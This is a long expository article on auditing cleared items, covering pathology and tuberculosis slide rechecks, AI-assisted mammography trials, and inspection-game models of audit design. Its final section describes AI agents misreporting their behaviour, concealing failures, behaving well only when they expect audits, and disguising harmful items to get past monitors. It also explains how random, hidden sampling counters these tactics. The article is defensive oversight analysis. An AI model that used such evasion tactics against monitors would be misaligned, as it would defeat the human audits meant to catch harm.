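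The researchers requested these slides along with 1,226 randomly chosen ones, two for each miss. Some laboratories had already destroyed theirs, as the law allowed, and one refused to send any. After further exclusions, 374 of the missed cases and 866 of the random slides remained. Three pathologists with 30 years' experience read the mixed slides independently, and at least two had to agree on a verdict.

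The pathologists called 54.6% of the missed slides abnormal. They also called 23.9% of the random slides abnormal, though the laboratories had originally passed them as normal. It is unlikely that nearly a quarter of ordinary negative smears were abnormal, so the 54.6% may overstate how many of the misses were reading errors. The pathologists knew the purpose of the study, and Macios and colleagues suggest that they may have expected to find many errors.

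The random slides allow a rough correction. If the pathologists recognised every slide with visible disease and mistakenly called 23.9% of the others abnormal, visible disease on about 40% of the missed slides would be enough to produce the 54.6%. Auditing only the missed slides would not have allowed this correction.

The pathologists also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement was 0.27 on the missed slides and 0.14 on the random ones, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore chose the experts for the next audit by testing them on a standard set of slides.

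This kind of audit finds serious misses very efficiently, but it finds them late. The pathologists read the slides between 2019 and 2021, and the women had given the smears between 2010 and 2013. The audit is also a poor way to measure recall. In the same period, 1,306 abnormal smears came before a cancer diagnosis, which would put recall at 1,306 / (1,306 + 613), or 68%. But that figure leaves out screening's best results, in which doctors treat the changes before they become cancer, because those cases never enter the registry.

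### Lot sampling of tuberculosis slides

Tuberculosis laboratories have a similar problem. Many are small clinics where technicians examine sputum for the bacteria under a microscope. Under older guidelines, supervisors were supposed to recheck every positive slide and 10% of the negatives, with only one person doing the checking. Nsawotebba, Ibanda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Impact of randomized blinded rechecking program on the performance of the AFB* that this was laborious and inefficient. In 2002, an international working group recommended lot quality assurance sampling instead.

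Lot sampling comes from factory inspection, where an inspector checks just enough items to decide whether a batch, or lot, is good enough. Here the lot is a laboratory's slides for the year. *External Quality Assessment of Sputum Smear Microscopy in Tuberculosis Laboratories in Sughd* (Chang, Luelmo and colleagues, 2016) describes how Tajikistan applies the method. Each year, a national coordinator sets every laboratory's sample size from the share of its slides that were positive the year before. The standard is a recall of 80% compared with expert re-readers, known as controllers, and the sample must contain no errors.

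The share of positives matters, as a simplified calculation illustrates. Suppose a laboratory reads 5,000 slides and calls 250 of them (5%) positive. If all those calls are right but recall is only 80%, the laboratory has missed about 62 more positives, which is 1.3% of the slides it called negative. A random sample of about 220 negatives has a 95% chance of including at least one miss. If the controllers find none, they can be fairly confident that recall is above 80%. The table gives the number of negatives to check, calculated the same way.

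| Share of slides called positive | Laboratory with 500 slides a year | Laboratory with 5,000 slides a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 340 | 550 |
| 5% | 180 | 220 |
| 10% | 95 | 105 |

A laboratory with ten times as many slides needs only a slightly larger sample, unless positives are rare. Rechecking a fixed 10% would cover too few slides in a small laboratory and often more than necessary in a large one. In 2013, controllers in Tajikistan rechecked 105 of the 5,273 smears from a laboratory with a positivity rate of 5.6% the year before, and 444 of the 561 from one with a rate of 0.47%.

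The method requires a manageable number of re-readings because tuberculosis is fairly common among the people tested. In the running example, where only 0.01% of items are harmful, the same standard would require about 138,000 reviews of cleared items.

The zero-error rule is also harsh. With 5,000 slides and 5% positives, a laboratory with a recall of 95% would have at least one miss in its sample nearly half the time. An error is therefore a reason to investigate a laboratory, but it does not prove that it is bad. In the Tajik region that Chang and colleagues studied, 10 of 22 laboratories had no errors in 2011 and 16 had none in 2013.

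Both countries mix positive and negative slides and hide the original results from the controller who re-reads them. In Uganda, a supervisor chooses slides from the laboratory's register, not from the slide box, and gives the controller only the slides and their identification numbers. If the controller disagrees with the laboratory, a second controller decides. A controller who received only negatives could call every slide negative without looking and seem right almost every time, but with positives included, that controller would repeatedly contradict the laboratory. The positives also show how often controllers miss disease, which American laboratories could not learn from re-reading negatives alone.

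In the 660 Ugandan laboratories that took part from 2008 to 2017, the false omission rate fell from 2.9% to 0.7%, and recall rose from 89% to 95%. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from rechecking, because Uganda also gave laboratories better microscopes, retrained technicians and encouraged the hiring of more qualified staff, and Nsawotebba and colleagues had no comparison group.

The samples were also too small to judge individual laboratories. The programme aimed to recheck 40 slides per laboratory each year, but in 2017 it rechecked about 23, of which about 20 were negative. Even if all 20 were correct, a laboratory's false omission rate could be as high as 14%. Across the network, controllers rechecked about 28,000 negative slides that year, which is plenty to track the average rate.

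## Deciding which cleared items can go unread: AI in breast screening

Cervical laboratories usually read a slide in full only once, so re-reading it is extra work. In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists already read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although more than 99% of the women have no cancer. Radiologists are in short supply, so programmes would like to know which readings they can drop and whether they could use the time saved to find more cancers elsewhere.

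In Germany, the two radiologists read each scan independently, which is called double reading. If either finds a scan suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to call the woman back for more tests, such as an ultrasound. Screening programmes call this a "recall", but "calling back" is clearer because recall is also the statistical term for the share of cancers that screening finds.

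If the radiologists clear the scan, the woman gets a normal result and waits, usually about two years, for her next screening. A cancer diagnosed during that wait is called an interval cancer. A programme can learn about its misses from interval cancers, but only late, and some of these cancers were invisible or did not yet exist at the time of the scan. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, report that Norway's programme found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings between 2017 and 2021, while another 1.8 per 1,000 were diagnosed as interval cancers. Its recall was therefore about 78%.

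### Normal tags and alerts in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. An AI system scored every scan and applied two thresholds. It tagged the lowest-scoring scans, just under 60% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. The highest-scoring 1.5% had a safety net. The radiologist first read each of these scans without the AI's help. If the radiologist cleared the scan, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the verdict or reject the alert.

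Each threshold therefore produced a group of cleared scans. The AI system cleared the scans it tagged normal, although radiologists still read them. A radiologist had already cleared every scan that led to an alert. The table shows what further review found among the 260,739 women in the AI group, for whom at least one radiologist used the AI software.

| | Scans the AI system tagged normal | Scans a radiologist cleared despite a very high AI score |
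|---|---|---|
| Scans | 154,891 | 2,233 |
| Women called back | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |
| Scans per cancer found | 7,745 | 11 |
| Women called back per cancer found | 95 | 3 |

A scan with an alert was about 700 times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis as a scan with a normal tag. Radiologists spent longer on the alerts, a median of 99 seconds compared with 16, but reading them still led to roughly 100 times as many cancer diagnoses per minute. Alerts also led to a diagnosis more often than ordinary flagged scans did, since only about 1 in 19 of the scans in this group that reached a consensus conference showed cancer.

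Fewer than 1% of the scans led to an alert, but those scans accounted for 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. Reviewing cleared items can therefore be a very good use of time when a second scorer picks which ones to review.

The benefit is probably somewhat smaller than the figure of 204 cancers suggests. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would have missed all of them without the alerts, but each alert went to one radiologist, and the other radiologist reading the scan may already have flagged it. Also, 61 of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, which in some women would never cause harm. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected involved cancer.

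A comparison with women whose radiologists did not use the software also favours AI. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, and they called back slightly fewer women when using AI. But radiologists chose whether to use the software for each scan. Some used it for the scans tagged normal and switched to their usual program for the rest, which left a larger share of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group, which should remove most of this bias.

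Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, are wary of studies like this one. They found that non-randomised studies reported larger and more precise gains on average than randomised and paired trials, as one would expect if such biases remained. But the one large randomised trial found a bigger increase in detection than PRAIM did, so bias is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

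### Cancers that nobody saw

The figure of one cancer in 7,745 normal-tagged scans counts only the 20 cancers that radiologists noticed, so a programme should not treat 20 as the total. PRAIM had not followed the women for long enough to count interval cancers. At Norway's rate, the AI group would have about 470 of them. Even if only a fifth of those women had normal-tagged scans, the total would rise from 20 to 114, or one cancer in about 1,360 scans. Radiologists could not necessarily have seen the extra cancers on the scans.

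The tag may also have affected how carefully radiologists looked. In the comparison group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI system had scored as normal, or about one in 4,290. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers among the normal-tagged scans instead of 20. The numbers are small, so chance could explain much of the difference, and radiologists in the AI group called back a slightly larger share of the women with normal-tagged scans. Still, the possible effect is a good reason to hide the tag from some readers, just as a laboratory should hide why it chose a slide.

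Eisemann and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read. Compared with screening without AI, detection would still have been 16.7% higher (17.6% in the main analysis), and the programme would have called back 15% fewer women. The alerts led to about ten times as many cancer detections as radiologists' readings of the normal-tagged scans, so skipping those readings would have missed few cancers by comparison.

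### How many scans the second scorer should dispute

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used a much lower threshold than PRAIM for disputing a clearance. They studied 15,356 women at six sites in one German screening unit. Two radiologists read every scan, and the consensus conference also discussed any scan that the AI software gave its top score, even if both radiologists had cleared it. The software gave that score to about 8% of scans, whereas PRAIM's safety net covered 1.5%.

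The conference had to discuss 2,264 scans instead of 1,403, and the extra 861 led to the detection of 10 more cancers, or 1 in 86. The gain per 1,000 women was about 0.65 cancers, similar to PRAIM's 0.78, but reviewers had to look at disputed scans from 5.6% of women, compared with 0.9% in PRAIM. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different software, and in PRAIM only one radiologist had to clear a scan before an alert appeared. Still, it suggests that a second scorer can provide most of its benefit when people review only the cleared scans it scores as most suspicious.

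The extra cancers were also less dangerous than average. All nine invasive cancers that only the software detected were of a type that tends to grow slowly. The software missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, and four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Software that finds 10 extra cancers but misses 13 others is useful alongside the radiologists, but replacing them with it would miss some of the most aggressive cancers. Lehnen and colleagues list the combined recall of the two radiologists and the software as 100%, but only because the study doesn't count cancers that all three missed.

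Reviewers can dismiss a second scorer's false alarms more easily if they have the right information, such as a woman's earlier scans. Martiniussen and colleagues looked at 120 scans that two AI models had placed in their top 5% but that had been followed by up to six years without cancer. In about 70% of them, the models had marked calcifications, small calcium deposits that are common in healthy breasts. Radiologists judged 93% of the cases negative when they had the earlier scans, compared with 58% when they didn't. They knew that none of the women had cancer, which must have made them less cautious, but this applied equally with and without the earlier scans.

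Adding AI without cutting any human reading can be poor value. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* models the British programme. Adding AI to two human readers gave the largest health gain but cost £73 more per woman. This works out to about £317,000 for each extra year of life in full health, far above the model's £20,000 limit. Replacing one of the two readers with AI saved £31 per woman and kept about four fifths of the health gain.

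The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reports a Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues in which a third reading added little. Two radiologists found 4.50 cancers per 1,000 women, one radiologist with AI found 4.70, and two radiologists with AI found 4.84. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI achieved more than half of the gain from adding AI to both.

### MASAI, a randomised trial of one reader or two

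The MASAI trial in Sweden avoided PRAIM's selection problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. It also followed them for two years to count interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The AI software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced the reading workload by 44%, from two readings per scan to about 1.1. Every scan still had a human reader, so the trial tested dropping the second reading of scans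 that scored below 10 rather than leaving them unread.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity is 100% minus the false-positive rate, so the AI-supported group did not pay for its higher recall with more false alarms.

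The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval, 1.18, is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed.

The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise, so this result does not establish that AI reduces them. An 18% rise would mean about 17 more interval cancers in a group of this size. Passing the test means only that any harm is probably smaller than the 20% margin, and people may reasonably disagree about whether that margin was strict enough. The result is still good for a method that needs little more than half as much reading.

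The increase in recall, unlike the fall in interval cancers, was statistically significant. The trial counts only interval cancers as misses, so recall can rise because screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers hardly change. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That is an increase of 1.4 per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000.

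Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones found with AI would probably have come to light more than two years later, or never. Finding them may still have helped the women. Most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the expert panel regards as a sign of real benefit. But some small invasive cancers grow very slowly, so the number of later cancers in each group would be better evidence.

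The trial cannot separate the effect of the marks from the effect of assigning readers by score. The marks might have helped readers find all the extra cancers, while single reading missed a few. The low-scoring scans are of some concern, because *Performance across different versions* also reports that only about 45% of interval cancers in a Norwegian cohort had received the top score. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have had one reader.

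A newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it did not give that score to a larger share of interval cancers. A developer who tested the update only on cancers radiologists had already found would have seen a clear improvement and might have expected fewer missed cancers too.

### Gross, net and adjusted misses

A programme that leaves some scans unread needs to know how many more cancers it would miss. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to calculate this from old scans. The researchers used 114,229 scans from one American institution, 864 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within 12 months. Radiologists had read all the scans and caught 716 of the cancers. The researchers scored each scan with Mirai, an AI model that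 estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer, and worked out what would have happened if nobody had read the low-scoring ones.

They define three versions of the false omission rate, each with the number of unread scans as its denominator:

- The gross rate counts every cancer among the unread scans.
- The net rate counts only those that radiologists had caught, because the programme would have missed the others anyway.
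- The adjusted net rate also subtracts any extra cancers that radiologists would find among the scans they still read.

If the programme left the lowest-scoring 36% of scans unread, those scans would include 49 cancers, a gross rate of 0.12%. Radiologists had caught 30 of these, a net rate of 0.07%. If it left the lowest-scoring 75% unread, they would include 223 cancers (0.26% gross), of which radiologists had caught 141 (0.17% net).

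The adjustment rests on the assumption that radiologists with fewer and more suspicious scans to read might find cancers they would otherwise have missed. In Bernstein and colleagues' main example, radiologists find 30% of those cancers. With 36% of scans unread, the remaining scans include 129 cancers that radiologists had missed. Finding 30% of them recovers about 39, more than the 30 cancers lost, so Bernstein and colleagues treat this as a threshold with no net increase in misses. With 75% unread, the remaining scans include only 66 missed cancers. Finding 30% of them recovers 20, which leaves a net loss of 121.

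The researchers say the 30% figure is hypothetical, so the break-even percentage is more useful. It is easy to calculate from their counts.

| Scans left unread | Cancers among them | Of these, caught by radiologists | Cancers that radiologists missed among the other scans | Share of those they would need to find to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 147 | 1% |
| 21% | 17 | 11 | 142 | 8% |
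| 36% | 49 | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 50% | 98 | 56 | 106 | 53% |
| 61% | 150 | 93 | 91 | 102% |
| 75% | 223 | 141 | 66 | 214% |

If more than about 60% of scans went unread, no improvement in reading the rest could make up for the loss, because the unread scans would contain more cancers that radiologists could have caught than they had missed in all the other scans. If only 10% or 21% went unread, even a slight improvement would be enough.

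An average rate can also hide how much more common cancer is among the highest-scoring scans in the unread pile than among the lowest. Radiologists had caught one cancer in about 5,600 scans among the lowest-scoring 10%, but one in about 320 among those ranked between 61% and 75%. Under the marginal rule, a programme should set its threshold by whether that last group is worth reading, not by the average for the whole pile.

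The 75% threshold comes from a common statistical rule that maximises the sum of recall and specificity (Youden's J). This sample had 131 healthy scans for every cancer, so under this rule, missing one cancer counts as no worse than having to read 131 healthy scans. Reading that many would take less than an hour and a half at the 39 seconds that PRAIM's radiologists averaged on normal-tagged scans. Hardly any programme would accept that trade if it were stated openly.

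The choice of AI system also matters a great deal. In PRAIM's comparison group, the AI system scored 53% of scans as normal, and these contained 25 of the 1,202 cancers that radiologists found, or 2%. If Mirai were used to leave the same share of scans unread, the unread scans would contain 65 of 716 cancers, or 9%. The two groups of women differ, and Bernstein and colleagues did not set out to recommend Mirai for this purpose. But the gap is large enough that a programme should test its own system on its own scans before it leaves any unread.

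### How many misses were visible at all

Reviewing a cleared scan can catch a cancer only if signs of it are visible. Radiologists find out how often they are by re-examining the scans of women who later developed interval cancers.

In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) had three Norwegian radiologists re-examine scans from 46 interval cancers. The radiologists knew where each cancer had appeared. They found obvious signs at that spot in 17% of cases, subtle signs that would not necessarily have justified calling the woman back in 22%, and non-specific signs in 20%. In the other 41%, they saw nothing that warranted further tests.

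Knowing where a cancer is makes its signs on a scan seem more obvious than they were. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reduced this problem by mixing scans from 119 Swiss women with interval cancers with 90 normal scans and hiding the location of the cancers. Their radiologists would have called back 37 of the 119 women, or 31%. British estimates are lower. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* puts the share of interval cancers that readers missed at 13% in one group of women and about 20% in the national programme.

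By these estimates, another careful reading would have missed most interval cancers. Finding them earlier would require a different test, such as MRI, or more frequent screening.

The Swiss review also shows that first readers had flagged many of the visible misses. Of the 37 potentially missed cancers, 23 had gone to a consensus conference at the original screening, and 15 of the women had had further tests, which failed to find the cancer. For these women, the error came at the conference or later. An audit limited to scans that both readers had cleared would have left out most of the visible misses.

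AI software could draw attention to some of these cancers, but far from all. In the Norwegian review, it marked the right place in 16 of the 46 cases. In 10 of those, or 22% of all the interval cancers, the radiologists could see obvious or subtle signs themselves. In an American group of women who had had breast surgery or had biopsy markers in place, an AI tool located only 3 of 18 interval cancers, according to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*.

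High scores were not very selective either. In the Swiss study, 25% of interval cancers had an AI score of at least 50 out of 100, but so did 13% of women without breast cancer. Re-reading every scan with such a score would mean re-reading more than an eighth of all scans to reach a quarter of the interval cancers, some of which are not visible on the scan. This is another reason to give a second scorer a strict threshold.

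These reviews can be used to test the assumption that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed. With 36% of scans unread, they would need to find 30 of the 129 cancers to break even. If the Norwegian proportions applied, about 22 of the 129 would be obvious and 28 subtle, so they would have to find all the obvious ones and more than a quarter of the subtle ones. With the Swiss proportion, about 40 would be visible, and they would have to find three quarters of them. With the British figures, only 17 to 26 would be visible, too few to break even.

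The true share could be higher in the American data, which include only cancers diagnosed within a year. In Norway, 17 of the 19 cancers that were not visible on the scan were diagnosed in the second year, probably because they had grown since the scan. The difference was much smaller in the Swiss data, where 34% of first-year cancers and 29% of second-year cancers were visible.

Even so, 30% looks optimistic for an improvement expected only from having fewer scans to read. Leaving 36% unread would raise the share of scans with cancer only from 0.8% to 1.1%, which radiologists might not notice. In MASAI, where the software pointed to suspicious areas, interval cancers fell by 12%, which could have been chance. A programme that wants to stop reading a third of its scans would do better to use some of the time it saves on alerts like PRAIM's than to rely on its radiologists becoming more observant.

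## When the items are chosen to look safe

A person filing a false tax return can deliberately make it look ordinary, which a tumour cannot do. AI agents may be able to do something similar. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that they can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour and write reports that conceal failures. The hardest attacker to audit knows how the monitor scores items and tries to get a harmful item cleared with high confidence.

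How much this should change the audit plan depends on whether attackers respond to the plan and how hard it is for them to look safe. For simplicity, we assume that flagged items pass unless a reviewer confirms they are harmful, that reviewers make no mistakes, and that reviews happen in time to stop the harm.

### How much evasion would justify reviewing cleared items

In the first case, attackers ignore the audit plan. Some disguise their items so well that the monitor always clears them, but it still flags 80% of the other harmful items. The table shows what 2,000 random reviews would find in the running example, where 100 of the million items are harmful.

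| Share of harmful items disguised | Harmful items flagged | Harmful items cleared | Found by reviewing flagged items | Found by reviewing cleared items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 20 | 15.9 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 40 | 60 | 8.0 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 8 | 92 | 1.6 | 0.19 |
| 98.75% | 1 | 99 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.20 |

Reviewing flagged items catches more harmful items than reviewing cleared ones, as long as the monitor flags harmful items more often than harmless ones. The monitor flags 1% of harmless items, so reviewing cleared items would catch more only if recall fell below 1%. If attackers disguise a share s of the harmful items, recall is 0.8 × (1 − s), which reaches 1% when s is 98.75%.

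Even if every attacker could fool the monitor, 2,000 random reviews of cleared items would catch only one harmful item in every five streams of this size. So the fact that some attackers can fool it is a poor reason to read cleared items at random. Reading them is justified only if it changes what attackers do.

### Inspectors and people who watch them

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is obeying the rules, and each side considers what the other is likely to do. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to studies of arms control in the 1960s.

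*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the example of ticket checks on public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and each check costs the operator €0.60. If the operator checks more than 5% of passengers, a fare dodger's average fine per trip is more than the fare, so everyone buys a ticket. But then the checks bring in no fines, and the operator saves money by stopping them. Once it stops, everyone dodges the fare, and checks become profitable again.

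Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so both have to randomise. The operator checks 5% of passengers, so paying and dodging are equally expensive on average. One passenger in 100 dodges, so the fines just cover the cost of the checks.

Inspectors in Munich made checks about as often as this model recommends, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason is that regular dodgers recognised the inspectors before the inspectors could check anyone.

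An audit team that reads cleared items can expect the same pressure to stop. If the audits deter attackers, the reviewers find nothing, and someone will suggest reading flagged items instead. Avenhaus shows that false alarms make this worse, because inspecting someone who obeys the rules then produces only the occasional false accusation. An inspector who is free to stop will therefore sometimes stop, and the other side will sometimes cheat. If the inspector can credibly announce a strict enough plan in advance, the other side obeys.

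Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower sees it and responds. *Audit Games* (2013) applies the idea to a hospital that checks whether employees looked at patient records without good reason. The hospital commits to how it will allocate inspections and how harshly it will punish violations, and the employee then picks the best target. Harsh punishment also hurts the hospital, so it can't just rely on rare inspections and enormous penalties. The hospital does better by committing than it would in any equilibrium without commitment.

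*Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) finds that an enforcer can sometimes do better by waiting to see how much offending there is and adjusting to it than by committing in advance. Waiting helps little with cleared items, because the organisation can't see how much harm it has cleared without auditing them.

Whether heavier penalties help also depends on whether the auditor commits to a plan in advance. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies one AI model that answers questions and another that decides whether to audit the answers, with neither committing in advance. At equilibrium, a heavier penalty makes the auditor check less often and leaves the rate of bad answers unchanged, because that rate depends only on the auditor's own incentives. The researchers therefore kept adjusting both models' rewards during training,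 which cut made-up answers on programming tests by as much as 52%. By contrast, *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves that heavier penalties can only help an auditor that commits in advance.

### If looking safe costs nothing

Now suppose the organisation commits to a plan, attackers learn it, and they can get any score they like without giving anything up. They will choose whichever group has the lower chance of review. The organisation can raise that chance only by moving reviews from the other group, and it should keep doing so until the two chances are equal. The best plan is therefore to review 0.2% of each group, or about 20 flagged items and 1,980 cleared ones.

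The same argument applies within the cleared group. If a team reads only the items just below the threshold, where ordinary misses are most common, an attacker who can get a very low score runs no risk of being reviewed. To deter this attacker, reviews have to cover the lowest-scoring items at the same rate as everything else.

At a review rate of 0.2%, the chance that reviewers catch at least one of n attempts is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which is 18% for 100 attempts and 86% for 1,000. If catching one attempt is enough to identify the attacker and stop the rest, this rate protects reasonably well against a long campaign.

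*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to a company whose auditor inspects 8 of its 20 controls each year and notices 80% of the faults in those it inspects. The chance of catching a given fault is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit and 69% over three audits. The book recommends inspecting the controls most likely to be faulty. This is good advice for accidental faults, but a company that knows the auditor's priorities can hide deliberate faults in other controls.

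If attackers don't respond to the review policy, uniform review would find an average of 0.2 harmful items in the running example, while reviewing only flagged items would find 16. An organisation that adopts uniform review gives up nearly all of those finds in return for deterrence, so it should have some reason to think that its attackers will notice the policy and respond to it.

If the system blocks flagged items automatically, all the reviews meant to stop harm should go to cleared items, so each cleared item again has about a 0.2% chance of review.

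Security teams face a version of this problem when they rank alerts by type. Some early models had the team investigate every alert of a higher-priority type before any of a lower-priority type, according to *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019). On a busy day, the team would never reach the lower-priority types. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) instead limits how much of the budget each type can use, so a flood of one type can't exhaust it. For AI agents, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to those that a threshold triggers, because agents may otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

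### Keeping the draw secret

Attackers can know the audit rate as long as they don't know which items reviewers will pick. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) prove in *Blindfold* that when AI agents are audited at random, the selection has to stay hidden until the agent has acted. If an agent can tell when an audit is coming, it can behave well in the audited cases and badly in the others. Reviewers will then find a clean sample and underestimate the rate of violations, and raising the audit rate doesn't make the estimate valid.

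The simplest protection is to draw the sample after the act, when the agent can no longer change what it did. A review at that point can't prevent the act, so an organisation that needs to stop harm before it happens has to review earlier and take more care to hide which items it draws.

Attackers can also learn from audits that have already happened. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and a violator who can count the visits. If the inspector has one inspection for two periods, and a caught violator loses as much as a successful one gains, the best plan is to inspect in the first period with a probability of one third and otherwise save the visit for the second. A probability of one half is too high, because the violator can act safely in the second period whenever the inspector has used the inspection in the first.

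If the inspector commits to such a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules while inspections remain. A review team with a visible weekly quota has the same weakness once it uses up the quota, so it should sample from the whole week after the week ends.

### If looking safe has a price

Disguising an attack usually reduces what the attacker gains if it succeeds. A thief who wants a transfer to look ordinary may have to take less money, and an agent that has to keep its work looking normal may do less harm. In this example, a successful attack is worth 1 to the attacker if undisguised and 0.6 if disguised. An attack that reviewers catch is worth nothing and, for now, brings no further penalty.

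If a flagged item is reviewed with probability f and a cleared item with probability c, the attacker's average payoff is 1 − f without a disguise and 0.6 × (1 − c) with one. When 2,000 reviews all go to the 10,079 flagged items, f is about 20% and c is zero, so the average payoff is about 0.8 without a disguise and 0.6 with one. The attacker therefore doesn't use a disguise, and moving reviews to cleared items would only increase the payoff of an undisguised attack.

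This changes when f reaches 40%, which takes about 4,032 reviews. From then on, the organisation has to keep the two payoffs equal:

1 − f = 0.6 × (1 − c).

With 6,000 reviews, about 4,044 should go to flagged items and 1,956 to cleared ones. The table shows how the best division changes with how much the attacker gives up to look safe, along with the share of the full payoff the attacker can still expect.

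| Cost of looking safe | 2,000 reviews: flagged / cleared | Attacker expects | 6,000 reviews: flagged / cleared | Attacker expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 / 1,980 | 99.8% | 60 / 5,940 | 99.4% |
| 10% | 1,017 / 983 | 89.9% | 1,053 / 4,947 | 89.6% |
| 20% | 2,000 / 0 | 80.2% | 2,048 / 3,952 | 79.7% |
| 40% | 2,000 / 0 | 80.2% | 4,044 / 1,956 | 59.9% |

When an attacker must give up 10% of the harm to look safe, tripling the audit budget reduces the harm they can expect to cause by only 0.3 percentage points. With 6,000 reviews, raising the share they must give up from 10% to 40% reduces expected harm by nearly 30 points. Improving the monitor so that attackers must give up more harm to look safe may therefore be a better use of resources than adding reviewers.

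A penalty for getting caught allows more reviews to go to cleared items. Suppose looking safe still reduces the attacker's payoff by 40%, but an attacker who is caught also loses nine times the full payoff. A 4% chance of review is then enough to make an undisguised attack no better than a disguised one, so only about 419 of 2,000 reviews need to go to flagged items, leaving 1,581 for cleared ones.

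Das and colleagues use the same balancing method for people who lie to get public benefits. One of their examples is a US programme that pays only applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency must decide how often to audit each level of reported assets. The method sets the audit rates so that the lies people might still tell are equally profitable, and it does not audit reports that are less profitable than those lies.

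They also assume that people who are indifferent will do whatever is worst for the agency. In one example, an honest report yields 1, a false one yields 2, and getting caught carries a penalty of 4. Auditing exactly a quarter of the higher claims makes lying and honesty equally attractive, so under this assumption everyone who could gain by lying will lie. The agency therefore has to audit slightly more than a quarter. In practice, an organisation should leave a larger margin, because it will seldom know what an attacker gains or what they give up to disguise an item.

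### The square-root rule

Uniform review assumes that an attacker can move freely between scores. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, considers a target whose score is fixed but whom screeners may need many attempts to find, such as a dangerous traveller passing through airport checkpoints. He argues that even screeners who know everyone's risk perfectly shouldn't concentrate on the riskiest people as heavily as those risks suggest.

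Let pᵢ be the probability that person i is the target, and let qᵢ be the probability of picking person i at each draw. Screeners keep no record of whom they have already cleared, so they may pick the same person again. If person i is the target, finding them takes 1/qᵢ draws on average. The average over everyone who might be the target is

Σ pᵢ / qᵢ.

The probabilities qᵢ must add up to 1, so picking one person more often means picking others less often. A small increase in qᵢ reduces the expected number of draws by pᵢ / qᵢ² per unit of probability. The best choice of probabilities makes this reduction the same for everyone, so qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. A person who is nine times as likely to be the target should be picked three times as often.

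Picking people in proportion to their risk makes every pᵢ / qᵢ equal to 1, so the sum is N, the number of people. Uniform sampling also gives N, so profiling this strongly is no better than ignoring the risks, because screeners spend too much time rechecking innocent people with high scores.

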